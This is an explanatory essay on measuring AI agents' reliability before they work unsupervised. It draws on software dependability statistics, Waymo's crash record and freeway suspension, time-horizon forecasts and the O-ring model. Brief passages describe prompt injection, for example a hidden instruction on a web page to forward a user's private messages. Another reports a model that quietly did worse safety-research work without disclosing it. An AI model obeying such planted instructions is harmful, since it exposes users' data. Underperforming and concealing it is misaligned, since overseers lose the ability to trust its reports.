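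They allowed one exception, for systems that act rarely but can be tested quickly. If a program receives one input a month and each test takes a tenth of a second, 16 days of testing would be enough even for the aircraft target. Some agents resemble this case. If an agent approves one new supplier a month, testers could run many copies at once and try it on thousands of invented suppliers in a day. Most agents also need far less reliability than an aircraft, so the required number of runs is often practical.

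Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, asked what a clean record implies about the future. If a system has run for a time *t*₀ without failing, and an observer knows nothing else about it, the chance that it runs for a further time *t* without failing is

*t*₀/(*t*₀ + *t*).

After 1,000 hours without a failure, the system has an even chance of running another 1,000 without one, but only a 9% chance of running another 10,000. More confidence has to come from other evidence, such as knowledge of the design. Such evidence is easier to get for a bridge than for software, because a bridge that holds 100 tonnes will also hold 50, while a program can handle a difficult input and fail on an easy one.

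Littlewood and Strigini also warned that repairing a fault can introduce a new one, and that there is no limit to how much worse the new fault could be. They thought the only way to become confident in a repair was to run the system for a long time afterwards without seeing a failure.

Eighteen years later, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) noted in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* that cheaper computers had made much longer tests possible. They therefore put more weight on doubts about the test itself, such as whether it simulates real use properly and scores the results correctly. The same doubts apply to tests of agents. A company that can run 300,000 simulated refund requests still has to check how closely they resemble its customers' requests.

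### How driverless cars came to drive alone

Despite these difficulties, one AI system has earned permission to do dangerous work without supervision. In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND report, Kalra and Paddock calculated how far driverless cars would have to travel to show that they were as safe as human drivers. Crashes in the US killed 1.09 people per 100 million miles, so by the 3/*n* rule the cars would need to drive 275 million miles without a death. That would take a fleet of 100 cars, driving day and night at 25 miles per hour, about 12.5 years. Measuring the death rate to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years for the same fleet.

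Injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths, so a few million miles without an injury would be enough to show that self-driving cars are involved in injuries no more often than human drivers are. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test drives before release could not show that the cars' death rate was low enough, and that regulators would need rules that could change as evidence came in.

Waymo began as a Google project in 2009. In early tests of its self-driving cars, a trained driver sat behind the wheel, ready to take over. Engineers could then study each takeover and work out whether the car would have crashed without it.

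Waymo removed the driver one area at a time. According to IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), Waymo opened its driverless service to the public in Phoenix in 2020, San Francisco in 2022 and Los Angeles in 2023, and began a limited service in Austin in 2024. The company tests each new version of its software against set criteria before release and prepares a safety case, a structured argument, with evidence, that the remaining risk is acceptable. In unusual situations, a car can still request information from a remote worker.

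By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. They had been in about 183 crashes that injured someone, 82% fewer than the 1,024 that Waymo would expect from human drivers over the same distance in the same areas. About three crashes caused serious injuries or deaths, 95% fewer than the expected 58 or so.

This is Waymo's own analysis, and it depends partly on an estimate that people fail to report about a third of injury crashes to the police. Without that adjustment, the reduction in injury crashes would be about 74%. The analysis covers only surface streets and combines every version of the software, so it provides little evidence about the newest version. Waymo also acknowledges that it hasn't driven far enough to compare fatal crashes. At the average US rate that Kalra and Paddock used, only about three people would die over that distance,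 so even a record of no deaths would barely distinguish its cars from human drivers.

IIHS, a research body funded by US insurers, reached a similar result with its own method. Its researchers read the crash reports and kept only crashes that a person would normally report to the police. Over about 50 million driverless miles, they found 68% fewer crashes and 81% fewer injury crashes than among human drivers. The reduction in all crashes varied from 76% in Phoenix to 35% in San Francisco. In Austin, where there was little data, the driverless cars crashed 4% more often than people.

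### The freeway suspension

Waymo was slower to use freeways, and by November 2026 it allowed freeway driving in only five of its 13 operating areas, according to *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026). On 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways. Three cars had driven into an active construction closure, and a separate incident had involved highway patrol vehicles, according to *California orders Waymo to halt freeway rides nationwide* (Technopolis News, 2026). Waymo then paused freeway rides across the country but kept operating on city streets.

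The company also issued two recalls, one because its cars had entered closed freeway lanes and the other because they had failed to stay stopped for police hand signals. The recalls covered all 4,488 of its vehicles, according to Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*. Waymo says that nobody had reported a collision or injury from the closed-lane problem and that it was still working on a remedy, according to The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis*.

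The suspension is consistent with Waymo's good crash record, which leaves out freeways and counts only crashes. A car that endangers workers by driving through a construction site doesn't affect the record if it hits no one. Millions of safe miles on city streets also provide little evidence about how the cars respond to a closed freeway lane.

California's regulator also pointed out that cars kept entering construction zones despite an earlier restriction and the changes Waymo made after similar incidents in May. Something similar may have happened with school buses. Waymo recalled its cars in December 2025 for passing stopped buses, but The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query* reports that most of the known incidents happened after the date on which Waymo said it had finished installing the fix. This doesn't prove that the fix failed, because Waymo's mileage has also grown greatly,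 but it illustrates Littlewood and Strigini's point that a repair needs its own track record.

Waymo planned to continue freeway tests with trained specialists, according to EconoTimes' *Waymo Pauses Commercial Freeway Rides After California DMV Restriction* (2026). The company therefore returned to human supervision on freeways, where its driving had gone wrong, and let its cars keep driving autonomously elsewhere.

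### What carries over to software agents

Waymo's cars do one job, but many agents do several, and OpenAI's figures for different kinds of work show that the failure rate differs from job to job. Three thousand refunds processed without error are little evidence of how well the same agent answers legal questions. A company can make its evidence more useful by limiting an agent to one job, as Waymo did, and testing each additional job separately.

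Waymo could also compare its cars with human drivers, because police record crashes and states estimate how far people drive. Few companies have comparable figures on how many mistakes their clerks make and how much work they do.

An agent's mistakes can also be harder to notice than crashes, since a wrong figure can go unnoticed in a report for months. A year without complaints therefore doesn't prove that an agent made no mistakes. Anthropic's monitoring figures show that agents take plenty of actions, but companies lack a reliable record of which ones were right.

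In other ways agents are easier to test than cars. A company can run thousands of copies of an agent in a sandbox without endangering anyone, repeat the same situation exactly, and replay old cases where it already knows the right answer.

### Why a good test result may not last

A record without failures is evidence only about the agent that produced it, and AI companies replace their models every few months. GPT-5.5 came out four months after GPT-5.2. If a company's agent does 50 tasks a day, it completes about 6,000 in four months. Even if none of them failed, the company could only show that the agent was about 99.95% reliable before a new model replaced it.

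Some confidence may carry over from one model to the next. By Littlewood and Strigini's formula, a development method that has succeeded *n* times out of *n* has a chance of (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2) of succeeding again, if the observer knows nothing else. So if a developer's last five models were all reliable enough for a job, the sixth has about an 86% chance of being reliable enough too. That would be a good reason to try the new model, but not to let it make large payments without review.

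Princeton University's *Response to Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), submitted to the US government by members of the group that measured agents' reliability, recommends retesting agents at regular intervals because newer models are not always more reliable. Companies that choose a model only for its accuracy may get one that is less consistent than the model it replaces.

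An accurate test result can also stop applying because the work changes, even if the agent stays the same. Suppose an agent gets 0.05% of ordinary invoices wrong and 20% of those in foreign currencies. If one test invoice in 1,000 is in a foreign currency, the overall error rate in the test is 0.07%. If the company opens an office abroad and foreign-currency invoices rise to 5% of the total, the error rate rises to about 1%, which is 15 times as high.

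Attackers make average results even less useful. In prompt injection, someone plants instructions in material that an agent will read, such as a web page or an email, hoping the agent will follow them. A page of hotel prices might contain an instruction, invisible to people, to forward the user's private messages. Rabanser and colleagues mention prompt injection but did not test agents against attacks, so their robustness scores cover only accidental changes.

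The 3/*n* rule favours attackers. Suppose an agent has a 99.9% chance of resisting each new wording of an attack. An attacker who tries 3,000 independent wordings still has a 95% chance of finding one that works. The attacker can practise on a private copy of the agent, then use the successful wording against every company that runs it. A company is safer if it assumes that some attack will succeed and keeps any agent that reads outside material away from anything the company can't risk losing.

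In November 2026, OpenAI reported that one of its models had done worse work on some safety research without disclosing it. Repeated trials could miss this kind of failure because it is neither random nor visible.

### Widening autonomy in stages

A company can give an agent more autonomy in stages to limit damage while collecting evidence. At first, a person reviews every action. These reviews prevent some harm and test the agent on real work, as safety drivers did for driverless cars.

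The break-even rule suggests when to stop. Suppose reviewers catch a share *c* of errors and find none in *n* actions. The agent's failure rate is then at most about 3/(*cn*). Dropping review saves money if the failure rate is below *r*/(*cL*), where *r* is the cost of a review and *L* is the loss from a failure that nobody catches. The catch rate cancels out, so the company needs

*n* > 3*L*/*r*

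clean actions. With a $5 review and 500 actions a day, this gives:

| Loss from a failure | Clean actions needed | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| $50 | 30 | Less than a day |
| $5,000 | 3,000 | 6 days |
| $500,000 | 300,000 | 600 days |

In each case, the company spends three times the loss from one failure on reviews before it stops reviewing. It gets the evidence quickly when failures are cheap. But if a failure costs $500,000, the developer will probably have replaced the model long before the 600 days of reviews are over, so the company has to keep reviewing or find a way to make failures less expensive.

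The catch rate cancels out because a poor reviewer makes a clean record less informative and the review less valuable to the same degree. But the catch rate still affects whether the agent is worth using at all. If reviewers catch only 13.6% of errors, 3,000 clean actions are compatible with a failure rate of about 0.7%, above the 0.4% limit in the earlier example of a $5,000 failure.

When the company stops reviewing the agent's actions, it stops learning how often the agent fails, unless it keeps reviewing a random sample. At 500 actions a day, checking one in 20 gives 25 results a day, or 3,000 in four months. If failures appear in the sample, the company can bring back full review for that kind of action, as Waymo brought back supervision on freeways.

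The Princeton submission recommends setting reliability thresholds that an agent must meet before it leaves the sandbox, with stricter ones for a chatbot that handles payments than for an internal research assistant. Littlewood and Strigini suggested in 2011 that some systems could have less demanding targets early in their use, provided that people openly treated this as a decision about acceptable risk. A less demanding target is easier to accept in a small trial. An agent that fails once in 1,000 actions fails once every ten days if it takes 100 actions a day, but 100 times a day if it takes 100,000.

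Waiting for better evidence can also do harm. Waymo cites a RAND study which found that releasing driverless cars when they are only slightly safer than human drivers could prevent more harm than waiting years for much safer ones. This argument is strong for driving because human drivers injure so many people, but it is weaker for office work that people already do safely, where a delay mostly costs money.

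By sharing incident reports, companies can find failures too rare for one company to find alone. Suppose an agent makes a dangerous mistake once in 100,000 actions, and 100 companies each use it for 10,000 actions. Each company has about a 10% chance of seeing the mistake, but together they would see it about ten times on average. The Princeton submission proposes a scheme like aviation's, in which people report incidents anonymously in a standard format. It also suggests labelling each report by the kind of reliability that failed, such as consistency or predictability.

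Crash reporting for driverless cars shows that such a scheme for agents would need to collect the number of actions as well as the number of failures, and to define in advance what counts as a failure. US rules require companies to report crashes, but not how many miles their cars drive. Waymo publishes its mileage voluntarily, but other companies don't, so IIHS could not calculate their crash rates. The reports also included many minor events, such as a car scraping its underside on the way into a car park. IIHS judged that only 22% of the 736 crashes on public roads with the automation engaged were serious enough for a person to report to the police. *Rise of the machines*, the paper on the study, warns that reading every report by hand will become unsustainable as fleets grow.

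## Whether reliability will be the limit that matters most

Showing that an agent can work without review takes time, but this holds back unsupervised work only if the agent could otherwise do the job. If the agent lacks the skill, or its owner can't insure it, making it more dependable changes little.

### How to recognise a binding constraint

Suppose a company's agents can write 1,000 code changes a day, its engineers can review 200, and its release system can handle 500. The company can release only 200 changes a day, so review is the binding constraint, the one that sets the number of releases. Faster agents wouldn't change that number, but doubling the number of reviewers would raise it to 400. If the agents became so reliable that nobody had to review their work, releases would rise to 500 a day, and the release system would become the binding constraint.

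A company can find which limit matters most by easing each in turn and seeing whether output changes. Software development provides some evidence of this kind. AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026), a digest of AI news, summarises a study that Ars Technica reported in October. The study found that coding agents produced more code but not more finished software, because human review offset the gain. This fits the argument that reliability is the limit, since companies would review less if they could depend on the code. But reviewers also decide whether the company wants a change, and someone would have to do that even if the agent were perfect.

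Running an agent on the same task several times helps to show whether reliability or capability is the limit. An agent that succeeds six times in ten can do the task but not consistently enough, while one that fails all ten times is not capable enough.

### How long the delay could last

Agents can do a task half the time well before they can do it 99% of the time. Time horizons give a rough idea of how long the wait is. If an agent's 50% horizon is *R* times its 99% horizon, and both double every *D* months, the 99% horizon reaches any given length later than the 50% horizon by

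*D* × log₂(*R*) months.

Kinniment and colleagues at METR put the doubling time at 3.6 months. If the hazard rate stays constant during a task (*k* = 1), *R* is about 69, and an increase by that factor takes 6.1 doublings, or 22 months. If the hazard rate falls as it does in Hamilton's estimates for agents (*k* = 0.6), *R* is about 1,160, and the increase takes 10.2 doublings, or 37 months.

| Required success rate | Delay after the 50% horizon if *k* = 1 | Delay if *k* = 0.6 |
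|---|---|---|
| 80% | 6 months | 10 months |
| 90% | 10 months | 16 months |
| 99% | 22 months | 37 months |
| 99.9% | 34 months | 57 months |

If the trend continues from November's 50% horizon of up to 27 hours, public models will be 99% reliable on software tasks of that length in about September 2028 or December 2029, depending on *k*. For one-hour tasks, the dates are about April 2027 and July 2028.

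In 2025, when horizons were doubling about every seven months, Ord estimated the delay in reaching 99% reliability at about four years, assuming a constant hazard. Horizons have since grown faster, which has roughly halved that delay.

Some doubts about METR's chart matter less here. If every horizon is too long by the same factor, the ratio between the 50% and 99% horizons stays the same, and so does the delay. The delay also depends on the doubling time, which changed by less than 10% in every version of ErnestScribbler's reanalysis. That would change the 22-month delay by at most about two months.

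The shape of the curve matters more. Ord reports a 20-fold difference between the log-logistic and Weibull curves' 99% horizons, which is only 4.3 doublings, so using the log-logistic curve would cut the delay from 37 months to about 21.

The calculation also assumes that *k* stays fixed while horizons grow. So far *k* has changed little as models improved, but if it came to match the human value of about 0.37, the delay for 99% reliability would rise to about 59 months.

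The 99% horizon may not grow smoothly either. Because of the flat stretch in difficulty that Nguyen and Fithian found, an agent that becomes 99% reliable on two-minute tasks might reach that level on half-hour tasks within months.

All these delays concern tidy software tasks. OpenAI's figures suggest that the 80% horizon has grown much more slowly for its researchers' own work, unless many of their requests were impossible.

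### Whether each nine takes the same effort

Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton think reliability will remain a barrier for longer, but they give a reason they could be wrong. If the reliability scores in their first results continued to rise in a straight line, agents would be fully reliable in three years. They reject this projection because they expect each additional nine of reliability, such as going from 99% to 99.9%, to be about as hard as the last.

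Suppose a reliability score rises from 0.70 to 0.80 in a year. If it keeps rising by 0.10 a year, it will reach 1.0 in two more years. But the first year's gain also cut the shortfall from a perfect score by a third, from 0.30 to 0.20. If the shortfall instead keeps shrinking by a third each year, the score will be only about 0.91 after those two years, and each tenfold reduction in the shortfall will take almost six years.

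This expectation doesn't by itself imply slow progress. Under the time-horizon calculation, each nine also takes the same amount of time, because a tenfold cut in failures on a given task always requires the same number of doublings. The disagreement is therefore about how long each nine takes. At METR's pace, each further nine takes about 12 months if *k* is 1 and 20 months if *k* is 0.6.

Experience with self-driving cars suggests a slower pace. Andrej Karpathy, who led Tesla's self-driving work from 2017 to 2022, described that work as a "march of nines" in an October 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*. A demonstration that works 90% of the time is only the first nine, he said, and each later nine takes the same amount of work. He recalled a faultless ride in a Waymo car in about 2014, six years before Waymo opened its driverless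 service to the public. He estimated that his team at Tesla got through two or three nines in about five years, which works out to 20 to 30 months for each.

Patel objected that much of the time spent developing driverless cars went into basic perception and common sense, which language models now provide from the start. Using a model in a new field might then be more like taking a finished driverless car to a new city. Karpathy doubted that models generalise so well, but he agreed that software is far easier to change and distribute than anything physical.

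Karpathy limited his argument to work where failure has serious consequences. Throwaway programs don't need to be very reliable, he thought, but a mistake in software that people rely on could leak the personal details of millions. Patel added that a human driver makes a mistake about every seven years, while a coding agent can produce seven years' worth of code in far less time. An agent that made as few mistakes as a driver for the same amount of work would therefore make them much more often than once every seven years.

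Karpathy's view only partly supports the Princeton group's, because reliability was one of several reasons he expected agents to take a decade. He also thought they weren't intelligent enough, were poor at using computers and couldn't remember what people taught them. At METR's latest doubling time, time horizons would have grown about twelvefold since he said this.

### Forecasts that imply a short delay

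The AI Futures Project, the group behind the AI 2027 scenario, expects much faster change. In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026) that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. At that point, a company would rather rely entirely on AI researchers than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. They also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. If both forecasts came true, agents would go from running research to being able to do all other white-collar work within about a year.

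Earlier versions of the group's model did include a reliability requirement. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) forecasts an "automated coder", an AI so useful that a company would rather lay off its human software engineers than stop using AI for programming. To qualify, an AI had to succeed 80% of the time on tasks of a given length (its 80% time horizon). Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the forecasters, lowered the length he required from three years to one.

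An 80% success rate is a less lax standard when the tasks are long, because an agent that meets it would be more reliable on shorter tasks. By the same formulas as before, and assuming a working year of 2,000 hours, an agent that succeeds on 80% of year-long tasks would succeed on 99% of tasks that take about 90 hours if *k* is 1, or 11 hours if *k* is 0.6. That would be enough for many jobs, though not for those that need 99.999% reliability.

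On METR's trend, such an agent would not arrive by 2027. If the 80% horizon is now about 4.5 to 7 hours, it must double more than eight times to reach 2,000 hours, which would take until about mid-2029. An earlier date requires the doublings to speed up. In their August *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) acknowledged strong disagreement about how much speedup to expect. They also considered it unclear which time horizon would correspond to an automated coder, or whether any finite one would. They now prefer to extrapolate coding uplift, meaning how much AI speeds up the work of software engineers at AI companies.

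Coding uplift measures how much agents increase an engineer's output, with no minimum success rate. Agents that get a third of their tasks wrong still count as doubling output if the engineer gets twice as much done after checking their work. This is reasonable for forecasting how fast a company will develop AI, but the measure gives little information about whether an agent can work unchecked.

Naam objects that forecasts of imminent superintelligence often rely on the same task-length data as METR's chart. His criticism applies less directly to the November forecast, which uses several other methods. One extrapolates research taste, or skill at choosing and designing experiments. Another extrapolates the share of Anthropic's research that AI does at each level of automation. This method partly accounts for reliability, because the levels depend on how involved people are.

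The forecast depends heavily on METR's study of Anthropic. METR estimated that the company was progressing at about twice its historical rate, and attributed perhaps 80% of the acceleration to AI. From this, the forecasters calculated that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, the chance of so large an effect by November was below 4% in even their most aggressive forecast.

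The delay could be short if that acceleration continues. For agents to reach 99% reliability six months after they reach 50%, horizons would have to double about four times as fast as they do now if *k* is 1, and six times as fast if *k* is 0.6. Reliability would also have to improve along with everything else, and the Princeton group considers it an open question whether it will. General methods such as reinforcement learning might improve agents in every respect, or developers might have to work on consistency, self-knowledge and other weaknesses one by one.

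### Other limits that could bind first

In some work, poor judgement may limit AI systems more than unreliability does. Reinforcement learning needs a signal of success. Software can provide one for code and mathematics, but not for a decision that takes months to prove right or wrong, such as which research direction to pursue. Newsroom America reports that models did worse than people when METR had them score philosophical arguments. Greater consistency would also not have helped the models whose evaluation designs METR's staff found useless.

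Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, found that progress had accelerated on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics. It warns that progress may have sped up less on work whose results are harder to verify. If so, the delay calculated from METR's software tasks would be too short for such work, and agents might not yet do it well even half the time.

Epoch AI also tested six models on its own staff's work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, not even the two that rank highest on its general index of AI capability. An agent can fall short of such a standard through poor judgement, occasional mistakes, or not knowing how the organisation likes things done.

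That last problem is about learning on the job. A new clerk who codes travel expenses wrongly will usually stop after being corrected, so one correction can prevent the mistake for years. Karpathy complained that an agent doesn't remember what it has been told. If a supervisor has to repeat the same correction every week, the agent may need permanent supervision even if it rarely makes other kinds of mistakes. Written notes that the agent reads before each task can help, but someone has to keep them accurate, and the agent has to apply them in the right cases.

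Better learning would therefore also improve reliability. The two limits are still distinct, because an agent could learn a company's procedures perfectly and then follow them only 95% of the time.

Computing power can partly substitute for reliability, through voting and retries. But if a company has enough chips to run 1,000 agents and needs five votes on every decision, it can handle only 200 decisions at once. The company might then see its problem as a shortage of chips, even though more reliable agents would need fewer votes.

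Organisations also take time to change. Rabanser and colleagues place reliability at the stage where developers turn a model into a product, and human, social and organisational obstacles at later stages. They suggest that the reliability gap may be one reason why AI has not yet transformed the labour market, but not the only one. Karpathy similarly expected the questions of law, insurance and public acceptance raised by driverless cars to arise in office work too.

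These "downstream" obstacles can also arise early. A lack of insurance, for example, can already keep a reliable agent from working alone. More evidence of reliability would help in that case, but not where the law requires a person to sign a document or where a company's departments can't agree on who should give up control.

### One weak step

The economist Michael Kremer's *The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development* (1993) describes how a single weak step can limit the value of a whole process. He named it after the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger in 1986. In a simple version, a process has *n* steps, each done with a quality *q* between 0 and 1, and its output is worth

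*B* × *q*₁ × *q*₂ × … × *q*ₙ,

where *B* is the value if every step is perfect.

Suppose a process has ten steps, nine with a quality of 0.99 and one with a quality of 0.60. It produces about 55% of its possible value. Making the nine good steps perfect would raise this only to 60%, so the weak step remains the binding constraint however much the others improve. Bringing the weak step up to 0.99 would raise the value produced to about 90%.

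Because the steps multiply, an error in any one of them also costs more when the final output is worth more. A step that loses 5% of the output costs $50 when the output is worth $1,000, and $50,000 when it is worth $1 million. Kremer used this to explain why highly skilled people tend to work together. It also suggests that companies will use error-prone agents first in processes with low-value output and keep people longest in those with high-value output, even if the tasks are equally difficult.

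Gans and Goldfarb apply the model to AI in *O-Ring Automation* (2026). In their version, a worker divides a fixed amount of time among several tasks. When a machine takes over some of them, the worker can spend more time on the rest and do them better. Those tasks then become more valuable, and the worker's income can rise. Companies may also automate several tasks at once rather than one by one, because a company can gain from automating them together even when it would not gain from automating any one alone.

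This is a reason to expect people to stay involved for some time after agents can do most of a job. But if people are left only to watch for rare errors, their involvement may not help much, because their attention fades when they find few mistakes.

The O-ring model doesn't show that reliability will be the main limit. A low *q* could equally represent poor judgement or missing knowledge. The model also assumes that nobody can repair a bad step later. If a company can test the result of each step and redo the failures, a low initial success rate mostly slows the work down.

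### Why AI research is different

The importance of reliability therefore depends on how much damage an error does and how easily someone can find the error. Under the earlier rule for unreviewed actions, an agent's odds of success must exceed the loss from a failure divided by the value of a success. If a failed experiment wastes $100 of computing and a successful one is worth $1,000, an agent needs to succeed only about 9% of the time. If a correct payment is worth $5 and a wrong one loses $5,000, it needs to succeed 99.9% of the time.

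Researchers often need only one success. An agent whose experiments each have a 20% chance of finding an improvement has an 89% chance of finding at least one in ten independent attempts. An agent making ten payments has to get all of them right, so it must be 99% reliable on each to have a similar chance of success.

This works only if someone can recognise the successes. Much AI research meets this condition, because researchers can try a new training method on a small model and compare the results with those of the old one. They can also time a program to see whether a change has made it faster. If an apparent improvement isn't real, a second experiment will often reveal that before the company builds on it.

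AI could therefore speed up its own development before companies trust it with ordinary unsupervised work, and there are signs that this has begun. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) reports METR's view that AI probably drove much of the gain, though METR had no decisive evidence. Yet in August, Claude did no part of Anthropic's measured research work without human involvement. If METR is right, agents made research much faster while still needing supervision.

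The evidence is hard for outsiders to assess. METR cautions that much of the evidence Anthropic redacted had several plausible interpretations. Some of the acceleration may have come from more computing power or better human ideas.

Errors are not always tolerable in AI research, either. A large training run can occupy a company's best chips for months, so a mistake in its setup wastes far more computing time than a failed small experiment. When chips are scarce, even a small failed experiment matters, because it takes the place of one that might have worked. If agents propose 1,000 experiments a day and the company can run only 100, judgement about which ones to run limits progress more than reliability in carrying them out.

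Safety research is harder to check than most research. If a test wrongly indicates that a model is safe, the mistake may not become visible until the company has released the model. Work on making models more capable gives quicker and clearer feedback, so it could speed up more than work on making them safe.

Faster research could in turn shorten the wait for reliable agents elsewhere. If the doubling time fell from 3.6 months to 1.8, the delay for 99% reliability would fall from 22 months to 11 with a constant hazard, or from 37 to 18 with a falling one. But customers, insurers and regulators would still need time to collect evidence about each new agent.

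Several findings would count against this order of events. If AI companies ran many more experiments without progressing faster, judgement or computing power would be holding research back, and tolerance for errors would help little. If researchers spent as much time checking agents' results as they saved by using agents, research would resemble the software projects in which review cancelled out the gains. And if companies stopped reviewing agents' payments or medical decisions and had few losses, while AI companies still needed people to direct their research, reliability would have been the easier problem to solve.
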